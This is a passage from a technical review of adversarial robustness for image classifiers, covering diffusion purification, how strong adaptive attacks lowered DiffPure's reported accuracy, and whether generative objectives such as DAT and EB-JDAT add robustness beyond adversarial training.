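The linear head kept about 60% accuracy under PGD and APGD but only 4% under AutoAttack, so results from the weaker attacks can be misleading. The features may still help a little, since both heads resist BIM far better than the vision transformer. This fits Huang and colleagues' description of diffusion features as "partially robust".

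### Cleaning the image first

Diffusion purification puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds enough noise to an image to drown out an attacker's changes, removes the noise over many small steps, and passes the result to the classifier.

Adding more noise trades clean accuracy for robustness. In CIFAR-10 tests by *ADBM* (2024), increasing the noise-adding steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found the same pattern with DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. With heavy noise, the network resisted every attack tried, while light noise preserved clean performance but left it vulnerable. Its accuracy with light noise depended heavily on the attack, at 46.3% under PGD but 2.2% under SIA.

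The first tests of DiffPure greatly overestimated its robustness. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) list three reasons why AutoAttack has trouble with such a defence: gradients can vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, storing all the steps takes too much memory, and the random noise changes the result each time. The original evaluation used approximate gradients.

Later researchers found ways around these problems. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked a shorter version of the cleaning process so that the gradients would fit in memory. Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over ten noise draws. The estimates below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the tests used different classifiers and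 settings.

| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Chen and colleagues | 44.53% |
| Attacker also controls for the random draws | 16.8% |

The weak attack therefore inflated the original score by about 25 points. Chen and colleagues report a much smaller drop under an L2 budget of 0.5, from 80.60% to 75.59%.

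AutoAttack's version for randomised models does not solve the problem. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites cases where it was weaker than the standard version, and used PGD with exact gradients instead. Habibi and colleagues used the randomised version to get their 76.63% with oscillator networks, which is another reason to treat that score cautiously.

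*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a new purification method that uses a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden patches of an image. Dou, Gao and colleagues found that small attacks badly distort how this network relates the patches to each other. Their method adjusts the image to undo the distortion, and they report the best results so far on four datasets. An attack on this defense has to account for the adjustment, as with SOAP and RDC.

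### Compression and randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves attacked images further from the originals, which contradicts the obvious explanation that it works by moving them back. On CIFAR-10, PGD moved images an average L2 distance of 1.08 from the originals, and after purification they were 3.64 away. The purified images were also less similar in structure to the originals than the attacked images were.

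Most of that movement comes from the diffusion model's own noise. Liu and Wei found that cleaning the same image repeatedly with different noise draws gave widely spread results, while cleaning many slightly different versions of an image with fixed draws gave tightly clustered ones. The versions started about 1.0 from their centre and ended about 0.24 from it.

They conclude that purification protects a classifier in two ways. First, when the random draws are fixed, it compresses differences between nearby images, including some of the attacker's changes, to about a quarter of their size. This protection remains even if the attacker knows the draws, and it was greater in models that compressed more. The rest of the protection comes from randomness, which makes a successful attack harder to find.

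Compression by a factor of four helps but is not enough. If it applied equally to adversarial changes, an attack of 8/255 would still be about 2/255 when it reached the classifier, and a standard network has little resistance to attacks of that size. This would help explain why accuracy falls to 16.8% once the attacker can account for the draws. Chen and colleagues similarly found that attacks left enough of a disturbance to fool the network that classified the diffusion model's output, without making the diffusion model generate a different class.

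### Does randomness count as a defence?

Liu and Wei treat the second source of protection as gradient masking. They found that the usual remedy, averaging the attack's gradient over many draws, does not remove it. Defenders of randomised methods can reply that a real attacker doesn't know which noise the system will draw next, so a test that reveals the noise is unfair.

The reply has some merit. Suppose that each of 100 equally likely draws has its own best direction of attack, at right angles to all the others. An attacker who knows the draw can use the full perturbation budget in that draw's direction. For an attacker who doesn't, the best compromise points equally towards all 100 directions and has only a tenth of the effect on each. More averaging can't close this gap, because no single change works better across all the draws. The randomness therefore does protect against an attacker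 who doesn't know the draw, and 16.8% is too pessimistic for that case.

But if an altered image fools the system on 20% of draws, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Tramèr and colleagues exploited the same weakness in GBZ, which sometimes misclassified even unaltered digits. The defender can prevent this by taking a vote over many draws, but the result is then nearly deterministic, and the attacker can target the vote itself.

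Noise can be a legitimate part of a defence. Randomised smoothing classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the image, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker has accurate gradients. DiffPure has no such guarantee when it classifies an image from a single draw, so its robust accuracy depends on what the attacker can do. It is about 45% in the best published tests that average over draws, lower if the attacker can resubmit images, and 16.8% if the attacker can predict the noise.

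## What does a generative objective add to adversarial training?

Adversarially trained classifiers are more robust than most of the generative and hybrid classifiers that researchers have tested with strong attacks. A network can also combine the two approaches by training on attacked images while learning to model images. Comparing such a network with one that uses only adversarial training shows how much the generative objective contributes.

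### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Madry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem, while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization is the usual training problem, in which each step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image with its correct label. Because this changes the weights, the next training step needs a new attack. PGD is also harder for the network to misdirect than the single FGSM step used in one-step training.

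The cat-and-dog features A and B show how this changes what a network learns. Feature A is +1 for a typical cat, feature B is +0.05, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. With the logistic loss, the two classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier's score | Loss on the clean cat | Loss on the attacked cat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| A + 40B | 0.05 | 1.39 |

Ordinary training favors the classifier A + 40B, while adversarial training favors the classifier A. Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy because it discards B, a fragile feature that is useful on clean images. Suppose an unusual cat has A = −0.2 but the normal B = 0.05. The classifier A + 40B gives it a score of 1.8 and labels it correctly, while the classifier A gives it −0.2 and labels it a dog.

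Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* compares nine adversarial training methods under L∞ attacks. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 82% to 88%, compared with 96% for standard training. On CIFAR-100, it ranges from 55% to 65%, compared with 81%.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Yin and colleagues count a forward pass as one unit, a backward pass to the pixels as one, and a full backward pass to the weights as two. An ordinary training step then takes three units. A ten-step PGD attack adds 20, so an adversarial training step takes almost eight times as much computation.

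### Why robust classifiers can generate images

An adversarially trained classifier can generate recognisable images without being trained to do so. To make a picture of a ship, the user starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the network more confident of "ship". Zhu, Ma and colleagues explain this in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* using JEM's two energies, E(x, y) for an image together with its label and E(x) for the image alone. An attack finds a point near a real photograph where E(x, y) is high, and the training step then lowers the energy there. Repeating this leaves a broad, flat region of low energy around the photograph, so a sampler that moves towards lower energy is more likely to reach a realistic image. In a standard network, the energy around a photograph is steep and its lowest point is elsewhere, so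 the sampler moves away from realistic images.

JEM reaches a similar shape from the opposite direction, by raising the energy of the images it samples.

To test the explanation, Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on images with random noise. Noise also moves a photograph to points of higher energy, but less efficiently than an attack, so enough of it should have a similar effect. Classifiers trained with weak noise generated shapes that were hard to recognise, while those trained with noise three times as strong generated recognisable cars, birds and ships, with almost the same clean accuracy. The researchers judged these images by eye, but the result supports the idea that flattening the energy matters more than the attacks.

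They then combined adversarial training with JEM's image term, calling the method joint energy adversarial training (JEAT). It improved the FID from 60.90 for an adversarially trained classifier to 38.24, about the same as JEM's. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was 30.55%, compared with 6.11% for JEM in their tests. But they compared its robustness only with that of other hybrids. *Your Classifier Can Do More* reports 55.08% under 20-step PGD for plain adversarial training, far above JEAT's accuracy. JEAT trains with a one-step attack, which may explain the gap instead of the image term.

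FID scores for robust classifiers also depend heavily on how sampling starts. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, sampled from one robust network in several ways. Starting from random noise gave an FID of 357, while a normal distribution fitted to each class's images gave 65. A difference in FID between two classifiers may therefore come partly from how they were sampled.

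### Are attacked images more or less probable?

Researchers disagree about where attacked images lie on the energy surface. Beadini and Masi, in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, attacked standard networks with untargeted PGD at 8/255. The attacked images had lower energy E(x) than natural ones, meaning the networks assigned them higher probability, and more attack steps lowered the energy further. *Your Classifier Can Do More* instead describes attacks as pushing images out of high-density regions into low-density ones.

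Much of the disagreement disappears once the two energies are kept apart. An untargeted attack raises the loss, E(x, y) − E(x), so it can raise the first energy, lower the second, or do both. Take the photograph of a cat with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose an attack changes them as follows:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 2 | 0 |
| Dog logit | 1 | 6 |
| Rabbit logit | 0 | 0 |
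| E(x, cat) | −2 | 0 |
| E(x) | −2.41 | −6.00 |

Under the model, the image is now about 36 times as probable overall, but only about a seventh as probable together with the label "cat". Beadini and Masi measured E(x), while *Your Classifier Can Do More* plots E(x, y). Both measurements can be correct, but a rise in E(x, y) doesn't show that the image moved to a region of low p(x).

The change in E(x) also depends on the type of attack. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label t, E(x, t) − E(x), and can do so by raising E(x). When Mirza and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network, untargeted PGD sharply lowered E(x), and a targeted version of APGD raised it. Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack left it roughly in the range of natural images.

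Mirza and colleagues say that attacked images are more likely only under the model, since the attacks still move them off the manifold of natural images. The network can therefore assign an attacked photograph of a cat a low probability of being a cat but a high probability as an image, even though such an image is unlikely to occur naturally. It is still unclear whether untargeted attacks also lower E(x) in a JEM, whose training shapes that energy directly.

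Because PGD images have low energy, Beadini and Masi tried to detect them by rejecting images whose energy was below a threshold. This caught 98.4% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly rejected 1.6% of clean images. They then defeated their own detector by adding a term to the attack that rewards high energy. The attacked images had energies similar to those of natural images, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to zero. An attacker can therefore largely choose the energy of an adversarial image, so a defence can't rely on it being unusually high or low.

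Energy may be more useful for understanding adversarial training itself. Mirza and colleagues found that the energies E(x) of clean and attacked training images stay close for much of training and then diverge. As they diverge, the error on attacked test images starts to rise, a problem known as robust overfitting. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked image, keeps the two energies much closer.

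They used these findings to give training images with energies near zero more weight in the loss, without adding a generative objective. Compared with TRADES, the better of their two versions raised accuracy under AutoAttack slightly, from 49.46% to 49.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.29% to 25.63% on CIFAR-100.

### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, provide the best test of adding a generative term. Their method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), adds two losses with equal weight. The first is the cross-entropy on attacked images, as in ordinary adversarial training. The second teaches the network to distinguish real images from generated ones:

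−log σ(−E(x)) − log(1 − σ(−E(x̃)))

Here x is a real photograph, x̃ is a generated image, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a photograph has an energy of −2.41, the network assigns it a 92% probability of being real, which adds only 0.09 to the loss. A generated image with an energy of −1 is assigned a 73% probability of being real, which adds 1.31 to the loss, so training raises its energy.

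To make x̃, the method starts from an unrelated photograph and takes up to T gradient steps to lower its energy, with no limit on the total change. This replaces JEM's noisy sampling. The logistic function also makes training more stable, because its gradient shrinks once the network confidently and correctly classifies an image as real or generated. JEM lacks this effect, so its energies can diverge. Training did not collapse in any of Yin and colleagues' 15 runs on three datasets.

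However, DAT doesn't learn a true probability density. Yin and colleagues show that the ideal solution gives every real image an energy of zero. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore learn only which images are possible, and would treat common and rare kinds of photograph as equally probable.

The network first gets full adversarial training, then a short joint stage with both losses. On CIFAR-10, the first stage takes 300 epochs, and the second takes 26 and increases the total computation by about 40%. The table compares the networks before and after the joint stage, using AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR and 3 for ImageNet.

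| Images and network | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: DAT | Robust: adversarial training | Robust: DAT | FID: adversarial training | FID: DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.43% | 91.92% | 75.73% | 75.75% | 28.41 | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.16% | 65.76% | 47.78% | 45.94% | 23.59 | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.91% | 61.31% | 39.96% | 39.96% | 15.12 | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | 71.25% | 64.45% | 45.86% | 45.84% | 37.33 | 6.23 |
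| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.25% | 75.78% | 33.38% | 56.40% | 44.46 | 3.29 |

The generative term greatly improves the images in every row, but robust accuracy hardly changes in three of the five rows. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy falls by 1.8 points, well beyond the standard deviation of 0.48 points between training runs. Clean accuracy falls in every row, by as much as 6.8 points.

ConvNeXt-L's 23-point gain in robust accuracy came from changing the norm of the training attacks. The original network trained against L∞ attacks, while the joint stage used L2 attacks, as did the test. Yin and colleagues also ran the joint stage with L∞ attacks, so that only the generative term was new. Accuracy under the L2 attack was then 33.40%, almost identical to the original 33.38%, and accuracy under an L∞ attack of 4/255 fell from 59.40% to 57.94%.

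### More weight on images, less robustness

Yin and colleagues also varied the generative loss on CIFAR-10. They compared the results with RATIO, a 2020 method by Augustin, Meinke and Hein that adds a non-generative loss to adversarial training. RATIO alters unrelated photographs to make the network confident about them, then trains it to give every class the same probability on the altered photographs. This teaches the network to be unsure about unfamiliar images.

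| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 92.34% | 75.73% | 33.04 |
| DAT, same image alterations for both losses | 92.68% | 75.93% | 15.35 |
| DAT, milder alterations for the generative loss | 91.86% | 75.66% | 9.07 |
| The same, with more weight on classification | 92.52% | 75.97% | 10.02 |
| The same, with more weight on generation | 91.16% | 75.11% | 8.77 |
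| RATIO | 92.23% | 76.25% | 21.96 |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the generative loss, which adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Some of that gain may come from DAT's 26 extra epochs of training on attacked images. RATIO adds 0.5 points without a generative objective, although it has no advantage over adversarial training on CIFAR-100 (47.74% against 47.78%).

Shifting weight from classification to generation lowers robust accuracy by almost a percentage point. Increasing the number of image-generation steps, T, from 40 to 50 also lowers robust accuracy, to 74.65%, while improving FID to 7.57. Yin and colleagues suggest that the generative loss trains the network to learn the features that best reproduce the training images, which can conflict with robustness.

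The generative objective adds almost nothing to the network's robustness, but adversarial training does help the network learn to generate images. When the researchers kept the generative loss but trained the classifier on unaltered ImageNet photographs, the gradients of the correct logit with respect to the pixels grew by orders of magnitude late in the joint stage. With attacked photographs, these gradients stayed bounded.

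One limitation is that every DAT network was already robust when generative training began. A generative term might have more influence on a network that learns both tasks from the start.

### Aligning the energies

*Your Classifier Can Do More* tests that possibility with energy-based joint distribution adversarial training (EB-JDAT). Its loss has three terms. The first is the cross-entropy on attacked images, and the third is JEM's image term, log p(x). The second is new and has the same min-max form as adversarial training:

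minimise over θ the average of [maximum over attacked images x̃ of E(x̃) − E(x)]

The attack looks for a nearby image with higher energy, and training then narrows the gap.

The version built on SADA-JEM reached 66.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of apparently 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 90.37%. The best of the nine adversarial training methods in the comparison reached 55.52% robust accuracy with the same network design. The paper's introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but its results list that figure under 20-step PGD.

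This looks like a gain of more than ten points from the energy terms. But the paper's own ablation, on the version built on JEM++, attributes little of it to them:

| Loss terms | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of attacked images | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| The same, plus the energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| The same, plus the image term | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

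JEM's image term makes no measurable difference to robustness. The energy-gap term adds 1.7 points, though the network without it collapsed at epoch 41 and so trained for less than half as long. The energy-gap term compares clean photographs with attacked versions and uses no generated images, so it is closer to TRADES than to a generative objective.

The first row is the most puzzling, because the paper describes this network as standard adversarial training, yet it scores 7.4 points higher than the best of the nine established methods. Most of EB-JDAT's lead must therefore come from some other part of the set-up, which the paper doesn't identify. The full JEM++ version also scores almost the same under AutoAttack (64.78%) as under 20-step PGD (64.88%), while AutoAttack lowers the scores of eight of the nine other methods by two to eight points. An independent test with adaptive attacks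 would show whether the baseline is really this robust.

### A separate robust model for each class

In DAT and EB-JDAT, the probability of the image still cancels when the network chooses a label. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) instead used a separate small network for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each was trained to give high scores to clean images of its own class and low scores to attacked images of the other nine. Yin interprets the score as an unnormalised log p(x | y), and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

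At an L2 budget of 0.5, the generative classifier had a robust accuracy of 72.27%, compared with 70.17% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 88.12% compared with 90.83%. Its robustness advantage grew with larger attacks, even though it had trained against smaller ones (0.3 instead of 0.5).

This is the most encouraging result for combining a generative objective with adversarial training, but the two classifiers differ in architecture and training budget as well as objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Yin also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on the test images, which tends to inflate the score.

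The attacks differed too. The attack on the generative classifier raised the score of one wrong class at a time, without trying to lower the score of the correct class. Suppose the correct class leads by 2. One change to the image raises the wrong score by 1.5, and another raises it by 1.2 and lowers the correct score by 1. The attack would choose the first change and fail, whereas an attack on the difference between the scores might find the second, which would succeed.

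### Generated images as training data

Generative models have helped adversarial training much more by supplying extra training images than by adding a generative objective. In 2021, Sven Gowal and colleagues used several kinds of generative model to make new CIFAR-10 images, then added these images to the adversarial training data. Their classifier has no generative objective and doesn't need the generative model after training.

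*Your Classifier Can Do More* compares several such methods on one network design, again under the L∞ attack. SCORE and Better DM are later methods that use diffusion models.

| Method | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the nine methods without generated images | None | 87.74% | 55.52% |
| SCORE | 1 million | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.38% |
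| Better DM | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |

Generated images add roughly six to eight points, though the training methods also differ. IKL allows a closer comparison. In RobustBench results collected by Mirza and colleagues, it scored 57.09% without generated images and 67.73% with them. By contrast, the generative loss in DAT added at most 0.2 points.

Better generators seem to reduce the number of images needed. Better DM matched Gowal's robust accuracy with a hundredth as many images, and its clean accuracy was almost four points higher.

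Extra images probably help because adversarial training overfits easily and new images cover more of each class. The network has to give the right answer throughout a region around every training image, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

The drawback of training with generated images is the amount of computation. *Your Classifier Can Do More* estimates that training with a million generated images would take about 1,438 hours on one graphics card, compared with 67 hours for EB-JDAT. For Gowal's 100 million images, the estimate is about 719,000 hours. The paper counts every generated image in every epoch, so its estimates for generated images are too high if an epoch uses only a sample.
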